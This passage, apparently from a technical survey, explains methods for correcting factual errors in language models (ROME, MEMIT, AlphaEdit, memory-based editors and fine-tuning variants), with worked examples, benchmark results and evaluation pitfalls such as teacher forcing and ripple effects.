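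The Outlandish results suggest that such errors are also the most likely to cause leakage. Model B already answers Ghent in three samples out of ten, far above the level at which priming appeared. Model C never does in ten samples, so the probability of Ghent could be below one in a thousand, and training on the correction might lead the model to say that other engineers were born there too. Pletenev and colleagues saw something similar when a model trained on ten new facts answered "Alençon" thousands of times.

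Correcting a model this way requires true documents, and there may not be enough of them about an obscure fact. A model asked to write thousands of varied texts about Marrant's birth in Ghent would soon have to invent parents, schools and local historians. In the experiments, a trained model learned such details along with the main claim, and mentioned Marconi's research in advice about university courses. The documents could therefore correct one error and introduce several others. A developer could limit the texts to verified facts, but this would reduce the variety that helps a model use the correction in other contexts.

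The method is also too expensive to use on minor errors. Correcting 3,000 facts with 10,000 documents each would take about 15 billion tokens of generated text. At the prices Slocum and colleagues report, that text would cost between $12,000 and $60,000, not including training. One training run can cover at least 40 facts, the number they planted in one model, but they didn't test thousands.

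## Changing the weights that store a fact

In document training, gradient descent determines which weights change. Locate-then-edit methods calculate the change directly from a prompt, the subject's name and the new answer, which usually takes seconds per fact. They rely on the lookup-table account, in which a feed-forward matrix $W$ maps keys to values. Researchers dispute what that account implies about where to edit, and recent work suggests that ordinary fine-tuning of a single matrix can achieve much of the same effect.

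### Tracing a fact to a layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which MEMIT and AlphaEdit extend. They used causal tracing to choose where to edit. Causal tracing runs the model on one prompt under three conditions. Their example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

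1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record every internal activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at a chosen token and layer.

The importance of that activation is the amount of probability it brings back:

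$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward layers (6.6 points at their peak, compared with 1.6 for attention). Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

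ROME edits one default layer per model, such as layer 6 in GPT-J, chosen from the average tracing results. Because it does not trace each fact before editing it, it can write a fact that the model never knew, which tracing could not locate.

### Writing one fact with ROME

ROME makes an edit in three steps. It first finds the key $k_*$ by running the model on 50 short random passages that each end with the subject's name and averaging the input to $W$ at the last token of the name.

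To find the value $v_*$, it searches for a vector that produces the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{z}(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

over candidate vectors $z$, where $o^*$ is the new answer, $p$ is the prompt and the $x_j$ are the random passages. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the model's continuations of "Ilse Marrant is a" with and without the new vector, and penalises changes.

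The last step changes the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$. In the matrix $C = KK^\top$, $K$ contains the keys that the layer computes on a sample of Wikipedia text. Many changes to $W$ would map $k_*$ to $v_*$, and this formula gives the one that changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, in total squared error.

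The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one. It shifts every key's output along the same vector, $\Lambda$, in proportion to the key's dot product with $C^{-1}k_*$.

The key also identifies only the subject. A model reads from left to right, so in "Ilse Marrant was born in" it computes the key at "Marrant", before it reaches the words about birth. It would compute the same key for "Ilse Marrant worked for". The model therefore retrieves the new value for questions about her employer as well as her birthplace, and only the KL term and the search for a suitable vector limit the effect on other answers.

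### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that keys and values have two dimensions, and that the two numbers in a value are the support for Brussels and for Ghent. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key is its own value. Marrant's key is $(1, 0)$, and the model answers Brussels. A colleague's key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which gives Ghent by a small margin. To correct Marrant's birthplace, we set $v_* = (0, 1)$. Then

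$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Marrant's output is now $(0, 1)$. But the colleague's key overlaps with hers by 0.6, so the colleague's output moves by $0.6 \times (-1, 1)$, from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. The colleague's answer is still Ghent, with more support. The answer for someone with the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ would have switched from Brussels to Ghent.

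The method in *AlphaEdit* (2024) avoids such spillover by projection. It removes from the update any part that would act on a protected key. With the colleague's key $k_c$ protected, the projection is

$$P = I - k_c k_c^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Pk_* = \begin{pmatrix}0.64\\-0.48\end{pmatrix}$$

Only 0.64 of Marrant's key is left to work with, so the update has to grow to have the full effect on her. Dividing by 0.64 gives the row $(1, -0.75)$ in place of $(1, 0)$, and the new matrix is

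$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The colleague's output stays at $(0.6, 0.8)$, but the update is 1.25 times as large, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

ROME can achieve nearly the same result through $C$. If the colleague's key appears often in the sampled text, it contributes more to $C$, and the formula steers the update away from it. The third row below adds the colleague's key to $C$ nine times.

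| Update | Marrant | Colleague | Person with key (0, 1) | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | – |
| ROME, $C$ the identity | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| ROME, colleague's key frequent | (0, 1) | (0.51, 0.89) | (0.64, 0.36) | 1.19 |
| Projection | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.25 |

ROME therefore protects the keys that are most common in ordinary text more than those of obscure subjects, while projection completely protects every chosen key, however rare.

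Protecting a chosen set of keys can change the answers for keys outside it. ROME left the person with the key $(0, 1)$ unchanged, because that key has no overlap with Marrant's, but projection switches this person from Ghent to Brussels. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so an update has far more room to avoid other keys, but the same limits apply. The required update grows as a protected key gets closer to the edited one, by a factor of $1/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If the protected keys span the whole space, no update is possible. A practical method therefore has to allow changes in rarely used directions.

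AlphaEdit's guarantee also covers only other facts. It doesn't help a model use the new fact, and AlphaEdit mostly failed when Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would apply planted stories.

### Writing thousands of facts with MEMIT

ROME edits one fact at a time, and a later edit can disturb an earlier one. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends ROME to many facts with MEMIT, which calculates all the edits together and spreads them over several layers. For each fact, MEMIT first finds a vector at the last of those layers that would make the model produce the new answer. Together, the edited layers must add the difference between that vector and the model's current one.

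MEMIT then edits the layers in order, starting with the lowest. If there are six layers to edit, it makes a sixth of the change in the lowest. It runs the model again, makes a fifth of the remaining change in the next layer, and continues until it makes the rest of the change in the last layer. It has to rerun the model each time because changing one layer alters the keys in all the layers above it.

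At each layer, the formula given in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) is

$$\Delta = (M - WK)\,K^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are now the keys of all the edited facts and those of $M$ are their target values. Unlike ROME's formula, this one is a compromise between new facts and old. In the two-dimensional example, it would move Marrant's output only to $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway to its target. Running the model again before each layer lets the higher layers make up much of such a shortfall, but nothing corrects what is missing after the last.

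The balance depends on the weight given to the old keys. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT multiplies the average contribution of an existing key by 15,000. One new key is negligible by comparison, but 10,000 new keys together have two-thirds the weight of the old ones, so large batches are more likely to disturb existing facts. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J in this way, and 10,000 edits took about nine hours.

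### What a ROME edit achieves

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test ROME. The dataset has 21,919 false statements, each with rewordings and questions about neighbours. Neighbours are similar subjects for which the original answer is true. For instance, if an edit makes the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, the model should still say that other Seattle landmarks are in Seattle. The table gives results for 2,000 edits to GPT-J, each made to a fresh copy of the model.

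| Method | New answer beats old | New answer beats old on rewordings | Neighbours keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME was the only method to do well on all three measures. The test is lenient, though, because an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both.

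A small edit can also change what a model writes about related facts. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him collaborating with the physician Joseph Lister and inventing the first vaccine. The model generalised, in a sense, by applying the new field to other parts of his life, but it had no facts to support the change, so it made up the details. A true correction could also produce made-up details if the model has learned nothing about Marrant's life in Ghent.

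### Does the location of a fact matter?

If the lookup-table account is right, an edit should work best at the layer where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J already had right. They traced each fact, used ROME to replace it with a falsehood at each of nine layers, and measured how far the probability of the falsehood rose towards 100%.

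Tracing did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but editing the usual layers changed them anyway. In a regression, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

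These percentages make the choice of layer look more important than it is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects its failure there. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is also little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with scores for rewordings and neighbours, with a second model and with a different dataset, so near-perfect results on one score can't account for it.

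They also tested whether tracing might better guide other kinds of edit, such as strengthening a true answer or erasing it. Across all the variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. It was most useful for an artificial task that copies the conditions of causal tracing. In that task, they trained the model to give the right answer even when they added noise to the subject's name.

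Meng and colleagues had found some evidence that tracing helps show where to edit. In their tests on GPT-2 XL, edits made around layer 18 carried over best to rewordings, and this layer is in the range where tracing had found the strongest effects. That comparison averages over many facts. Both results can be true if middle layers are a good place to edit in general but tracing an individual fact doesn't improve the choice of layer.

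Tracing has also been useful for choices other than which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues point out that it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where edits work better than at other tokens, though this evidence too rests on averages. They suggest that tracing shows where information passes through the model, whereas editing shows where an intervention can best change the output.

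They suggest that edits in the "wrong" layer can succeed because a transformer builds up information about a subject over many layers, and a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also see a problem with this idea. Earlier work found that swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, so layers should not be interchangeable as places to store a fact. Meng and colleagues had cited a different study for nearly the opposite claim, that changing the order of layers makes little difference.

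Later evidence favours the view that changing any one of many parts of a model can teach it a fact. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, taught 1,000 facts to three newer models, changing one part of the model at a time. LLaMA3-8B alone had 160 such parts. Changing nearly any of them, including attention layers, gave almost perfect success on the trained questions. Success on reworded questions depended more on the location. It was highest in layers 3–8, with a smaller peak in layers 20–25.

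For someone trying to correct an error, the main consequence is that an edit may only mask it. If the edit works by overriding other layers, the old answer may still be present in them. This fits what Holmov and colleagues found: switching off some of the weights in the edited layers usually brought the original answer back.

A ROME edit also leaves a trace in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the edit's rank-one form can help identify the edited layer. Anyone with a copy of the added matrix can subtract it and restore the original model exactly.

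### Editors that learn or route around the old fact

A different approach, MEND, trains a separate, small network to do the editing. This network takes the ordinary gradient for the new answer and turns it into a better weight change. Instead of relying on a formula, it learns from many practice edits how to make an edit apply to rewordings without changing what should stay the same.

The performance of such editors depends on their training data. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained MEND on a broad set of facts from Wikidata and tested it on CounterFact. Edits to GPT-J carried over to 41.9% of rewordings, and to 73.5% after the researchers added a small amount of further training data.

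Other systems leave the original weights alone and store corrections in an external memory.

| System | Where it keeps the correction | How it decides to use it |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | A small separate model that answers for the main one | A classifier judges whether the question concerns a stored edit |
| GRACE | A list of key–value pairs | The model's activation is close enough to a stored key |
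| WISE | A side memory beside the main one | A router sends each question to one memory or the other |

These systems mask the old answer by design. When the selector misses a question, the model uses its original weights and gives the original answer. GRACE is the clearest example. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts in GPT-J and left 99.9% of unrelated answers unchanged, but it scored 2.6% on rewordings, the same as the unedited model.

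Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, put the selector inside the weights. They argue that an edit has to solve two separate problems, what to write and when the new content should apply. ROME leaves the second to chance overlaps between keys, as when the colleague's key picked up 0.6 of Marrant's correction. ALOE adds a gate for each edit:

$$F(h) = Wh + U\,g(h)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, the columns of $U$ hold the corrections, and $g(h)$ contains one gate value per edit. A gate's value is exactly zero when its learned address doesn't match the input. Li and colleagues trained the addresses on rewordings, which should open the gate, and on other questions about the same subject, which should not. In the two-dimensional example, a well-trained gate would leave the colleague's output unchanged without needing a larger update.

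After 839 to 1,301 edits to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, ALOE gave the new answer to 95.5–99.9% of the edited prompts and kept at least 98.1% of unrelated answers stable, but it succeeded on only 21.7–47.2% of rewordings. The gates that keep an edit from affecting unrelated prompts can also stay nearly closed when the edited prompt is reworded. In a sample of edits to one model, they opened to 0.86 on average for the original prompts and 0.06 for rewordings, so the model usually answered a reworded question as if the edit had not been made.

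### Fine-tuning as an editor

Papers on editing have usually included fine-tuning as a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues argue that it looked weak because researchers ran it badly. The code they examined trained the model on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. They call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, because it passes through the whole set of facts several times.

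They compared the two on 1,000 question-answer pairs, training one fact at a time in both cases so that only the order changed.

| Model and fine-tuning method | Success, depth-first | Success, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, one layer | 75.3% | 99.7% |
| Mistral-7B, one layer | 41.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one layer | 58.7% | 99.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B, a LoRA variant | 3.8% | 90.5% |

During depth-first training of LLaMA3-8B, later facts overwrote earlier ones. Afterward, the model got 96% of the last 200 facts right but only 51% of the first 200. After breadth-first training, it got at least 97% of every group right.

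A common version of fine-tuning stayed near zero in either order because it computed the loss only on the last token of each answer, so it never trained the model to produce the beginning of an answer such as "Punta Gorda". *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already shown that two small changes made fine-tuning competitive with specialised editors when editing many facts together. One of them was to compute the loss on the whole answer and not on the question.

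Yang and colleagues also averaged the gradient over a batch of facts before each step, which did less harm to the model's general abilities, and trained only one carefully chosen part of the model, usually a single feed-forward matrix. They call the resulting method LocFT-BF.

One of their tests is unusually relevant to correction because it used true facts. They took 3,000 facts from WikiBigEdit, a dataset built from Wikipedia, and excluded every fact that any of the three models already got right. The table gives success on the edited question, with success on rewordings in brackets. RLEdit is a learned editor like MEND, trained with reinforcement learning.

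| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10.8% (10.8%) | 12.5% (10.1%) | 31.0% (25.3%) |
| AlphaEdit | 64.7% (51.2%) | 3.4% (3.6%) | 4.8% (3.7%) |
| WISE | 30.3% (27.0%) | 38.0% (32.5%) | 34.4% (30.6%) |
| RLEdit | 71.1% (63.3%) | 60.8% (46.5%) | 66.4% (58.5%) |
| LocFT-BF | 98.9% (73.8%) | 98.9% (75.0%) | 99.4% (53.3%) |

Fine-tuning can therefore make a model give thousands of true answers that it did not give before, though this test also doesn't show whether the model had believed something false or just didn't know the answer. The method scaled to 100,000 edits from another dataset, ZsRE. After those edits, Qwen2.5-72B answered 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the reworded versions correctly, and its average score on five general tests fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

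The comparison favours fine-tuning in one respect, because LocFT-BF trains on every fact many times, while the other methods apply their edits in succession and don't return to earlier ones. Yang and colleagues propose retraining on all the corrections so far whenever a new one arrives. At their reported speed of about 0.27 seconds per fact for LLaMA3-8B on ZsRE, one run over 3,000 facts takes under 14 minutes. If the same facts arrived one at a time and each triggered a new run, the runs would take about two weeks in total. Collecting corrections into batches avoids most of this retraining.

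A more serious problem is that the order of training can't explain why fine-tuning did poorly in the test by Meng and colleagues. They made one edit at a time, so there were no earlier edits to overwrite. Fine-tuning failed there because 90% of neighbours lost their true answers. Yang and colleagues did not measure this loss. They replaced the usual locality score with the five general tests, which include mathematics, translation and judging the tone of film reviews. A model could do well on all five and still get neighbouring facts wrong, for example by placing every Seattle landmark in Paris.

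*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) did measure locality. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B with LocFT-BF, only 1.9% of predictions on neighbouring prompts matched those of the original model. On ZsRE, where the unrelated questions are less similar to the edited ones, 51.2% matched. In Jeong and colleagues' CounterFact experiment, the average score on the five general tests fell from 62.1 to 41.9, whereas in Yang and colleagues' it fell only from 57.3 to 57.1. Both groups trained the same matrix, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

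Chen and colleagues report better results for fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, its average score over success, rewordings and, where tested, locality was higher than that of ROME or AlphaEdit on every dataset except CounterFact, one of the four tested. Fine-tuning thus deserves its new reputation for teaching a model many answers, but it has not yet been shown to leave answers about similar subjects unchanged.

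### Keeping the other answers in place

Jeong and colleagues tried to fix the locality problem by changing the loss. Their method, KLOD, stops raising the probability of a token in the new answer once it reaches 85%. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other possible tokens and in the model's predictions for the words of the question.

| After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B | Success | Rewordings | Locality |
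|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% |
| KLOD without the penalty on the other possible tokens | 99.7% | 52.7% | 9.2% |

Most of the improvement depends on the penalty that keeps the other possible answers in proportion. Like self-distillation, that penalty could also preserve an old error, because it keeps the old answer as likely as before relative to the other alternatives. Suppose Model C assigns 97% probability to Brussels, 0.1% to Ghent and the rest to other cities, and that each city is one token. If training raises Ghent to 85% and keeps the others in proportion, Brussels keeps about 14.6%. The model would then usually answer Ghent, but about one sampled answer in seven would still be Brussels.

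## Whether edits hold in ordinary use and reach connected facts

An edit can score near 100% on the usual tests and still fail when someone asks the model the same question in a chat. These tests give the model help that no user can give, and many include questions it could answer before the edit. Scores are much lower when researchers remove this help and edit only real errors. Correcting a fact also often leaves the other answers that depend on it unchanged.

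### How teacher forcing inflates a score

Editing papers have commonly tested models with teacher forcing, in which a program supplies the right preceding words before the model predicts each token of the answer. This is normal in training, but in a test it gives away part of the answer. For a right answer $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $q$, the score is the share of tokens predicted correctly:

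$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_t P(t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}) = a_i\big]$$

In ordinary use the model continues from its own earlier tokens, so one wrong token at the start can spoil the whole answer.

One question in an editing dataset is whom Grete Stern married. The answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose this name splits into four tokens, and an edit has failed so badly that the model would begin its own answer with "Walter".

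| Right tokens supplied | Model's prediction | Right token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Walter | Hor | Wrong |
| Hor | acio | acio | Right |
| Horacio | Qu | Cop | Wrong |
| Horacio Cop | pola | pola | Right |

The failed edit scores 50%, because the model can complete a name once it has the first half.

Teacher forcing can't inflate a perfect score, though. A score of 100% means the model's top choice is right at every step, so greedy decoding from the same prompt would produce the right answer unaided. Other features of the tests must explain why edits with perfect scores fail in use.

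### Five changes to one test

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined these features separately in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. Six editing methods averaged about 96% on the old test, but 38.5% when Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer as it would for a user.

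To find out why, they tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 of the questions, changing the test in stages. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. "Fine-tuning" here means training one feed-forward layer on the answer.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
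| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Removing teacher forcing lowers scores, but for every method except GRACE, the largest drop comes from no longer cutting the output at the length of the right answer. That cut had hidden whatever the model wrote next. One edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" correctly and then kept repeating the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, answered that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

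These failures differ because a user would still learn the right name from the first model, while the second contradicts itself. ROME's search for a new value rewards only the words of the new answer, not what follows them, so it's unsurprising that edited models keep writing after the answer. Instructions help with this. Without them, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 100% to 20.2% when it was left to stop by itself. Some of the gap between 96% and 38.5% therefore comes from the form of the answer, which extra training on when to stop might fix.

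Making many corrections in succession is harder. After 1,000 edits applied one at a time, fine-tuned models answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly, averaged across three models. The other methods averaged about 3%. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, but no method tested in batches reached 30% on Llama-3-8B.

### Correcting errors that models really make

Many older tests didn't check whether the model was wrong before it was edited. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that Llama2-7B already scored between 37% and 61% on three common editing datasets before any edits. Their own test, HalluEditBench, is more directly about correction than almost any other work on editing, because every edit replaces an error with the truth.

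The researchers drew 143,557 facts from Wikidata, in nine domains such as business, health and geography, and removed those with more than one right answer. They asked three models about the rest. Each model got more than 12,000 questions wrong, and the researchers sampled about 2,000 of these errors per model to correct. They used GPT-4o to write further questions about each fact. They compared seven correction methods, one of which, in-context editing, puts the right fact in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

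| Aspect | What the model had to do | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Answer the question it had got wrong | GRACE, in-context editing | Fine-tuning one layer |
| Generalisation | Answer reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions | In-context editing | GRACE, which fell below the unedited model |
| Portability | Answer questions up to six steps away from the fact | In-context editing, by a small margin | Most others, which fell below the unedited model |
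| Locality | Keep its answer about another attribute of the same subject | Fine-tuning one layer, in-context editing | All others on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, below 40% |
| Robustness | Stand by the new answer through ten rounds of challenge | ROME and MEMIT on the same two models | In-context editing and GRACE |

On Mistral-7B, the version of fine-tuning that did well on locality kept about 80% of the other answers but corrected only around 60% of the errors. It had scored almost 100% on the older datasets. No method did well on all five aspects.

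GRACE has the highest efficacy on HalluEditBench and nearly the lowest in the tests by Yang, Sun and colleagues. The scores differ because HalluEditBench repeats the exact question used for the edit. Adding a line of instructions before the question moves the model's activation far enough from GRACE's stored key that the old answer returns.

The poor locality of ROME and MEMIT is unsurprising, because their keys identify only the subject and HalluEditBench tests locality with questions about another attribute of the same subject. The locality score is slightly too strict, since it counts any changed answer as a loss, even a change from wrong to right.

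The unedited models could already answer some of the generalisation questions, even though they had failed the original question every time. Some of these correct answers probably come from latent knowledge and others from lucky guesses, because guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. HalluEditBench also identifies an error from one greedy answer, so its errors include both falsehoods the model holds and wrong guesses.

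### Editing out package names that don't exist

Some errors have no single correct replacement. For example, language models sometimes recommend packages, ready-made code that programmers install by name, that don't exist. An attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such names from three models.

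They selected prompts for which more than half of a model's five answers contained an invented name, and used 50 of them for each edit. Their method, BOUND, finds the five weight matrices that most affect the model's preference for invented names over real ones, then trains a small LoRA addition to each. The loss has three parts. One raises the probability of real packages, one penalises changes on related prompts, and one, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, lowers the probability of each invented name $h$ in the set $H$ that the model had produced:

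$$L_{\text{invented}} = -\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \log\big(1 - P(h \mid \text{prompt})\big)$$

The results for Llama-3.1-8B on prompts not used in editing were as follows.

| Method | Answers with an invented package | Answers with a real package |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83.7% | 81.8% |
| BOUND | 40.3% | 83.5% |
| ROME | 15.9% | 1.5% |
| MEMIT | 73.9% | 83.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.9% | 82.7% |

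ROME produced the fewest invented names because the edited model had almost stopped naming packages. When the researchers asked the same models for installation commands, the ROME and fully fine-tuned models named no packages, real or invented. As with refusal training, a lower error rate is little evidence of improvement without a count of correct answers.

BOUND's effect also carried over to other tasks, though less strongly. The share of package names that were invented fell by 34.0% in installation commands and by 12.8% in generated code. A package counted as "real" if it existed, so the gains don't show that the recommended packages suited the task.

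The penalty on invented names seems to have been essential. When Liu and colleagues removed it, invented names made up 56% of all names on a sample of unseen prompts, compared with 15% for the complete method and 44% for the unedited models on the full set. But full fine-tuning, which also trained only on real names, lowered the share to 28%. Raising the probability of right answers can therefore reduce wrong ones, but it didn't do so reliably.

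### What should change with one fact

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to correct Ilse Marrant's birthplace from Brussels to Ghent. A model that had learned the correction would also change its other answers that depend on the birthplace, and keep the rest.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What is Marrant's native city? | Brussels | Ghent |
| In which region of Belgium was she born? | Brussels-Capital | Flanders |
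| Does a list of engineers born in Ghent include her? | No | Yes |
| In which country was she born? | Belgium | Belgium |
| What was her profession? | Bridge engineer | Bridge engineer |
| Where was her colleague born? | Ghent | Ghent |

The country depends on the birthplace but happens to stay the same. The last two answers don't depend on it at all.

Two datasets from 2023 test this kind of list. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, which measures an edit's ripple effects, meaning the further changes that the edit implies. It covers facts up to two steps from the edit, and the editing methods of the time often failed to change them consistently. MQuAKE, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, contains questions that need several facts in a row, such as the region of the city where Marrant was born. Some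 of them depend on as many as four edited facts. Edited models showed the same weakness on these questions. A model could name a country's new prime minister and still get the prime minister's wife wrong.

### Connected facts in 2026

Recent results on RippleEdits are still poor, at least for older models. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit broke the most of these, at 71.2%, perhaps because many connected facts lie outside the set of keys it protects.

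The two rates may be hard to improve separately because the keys of connected facts overlap with the edited fact's key whether or not those facts should change. Huang, Liu and colleagues found that edits broke more facts when those facts' keys were closer to the edited fact's key. Closeness helped the facts that should change only up to a point, after which their different new answers interfered with each other. Their method chooses the new values for the whole neighbourhood of facts together and skips an edit if the planned change looks unsafe. It improved both rates by at least 7%, but it needs a list of the neighbouring facts first.

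In some tests, models scored even lower on multi-step questions. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) updated Qwen3-32B with realistic changes, such as a new head of McDonald's. They used invented people so that the model couldn't have learned about them in earlier training. They asked questions like "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" The table gives the results when the model answered without reasoning first.

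| Method | Reworded question | Multi-step question | Question needing two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7% | 3.0% | 13.5% |
| MEMIT | 61.7% | 3.6% | 15.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on reworded questions | 100% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Distillation, direct questions | 98.2% | 88.7% | 62.5% |
| Distillation, multi-step questions | 99.4% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

In the two distillation methods, a copy of the model answers questions after reading a short story about the change, and the edited model learns to give the same answers without the story. The best method trains on questions that use the new fact as a step towards another answer. Ordinary fine-tuning did surprisingly well on questions that needed one new fact, but fell far behind on those that needed several.

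Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, got more favourable results for ROME and MEMIT. They asked edited models multi-step questions in ordinary chat messages and let them answer at any length. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for agreement with the new fact, and the researchers rescaled the scores to a maximum of 100.

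| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The same models scored much worse on the older tests, which ask for the final answer as the next words of a sentence. MEMIT had changed more than the intended fact. When asked about another attribute of the edited subject, the models gave the new answer a higher probability than the right one in 70–75% of cases. In the example, a model might favour "Ghent" when asked for Marrant's profession.

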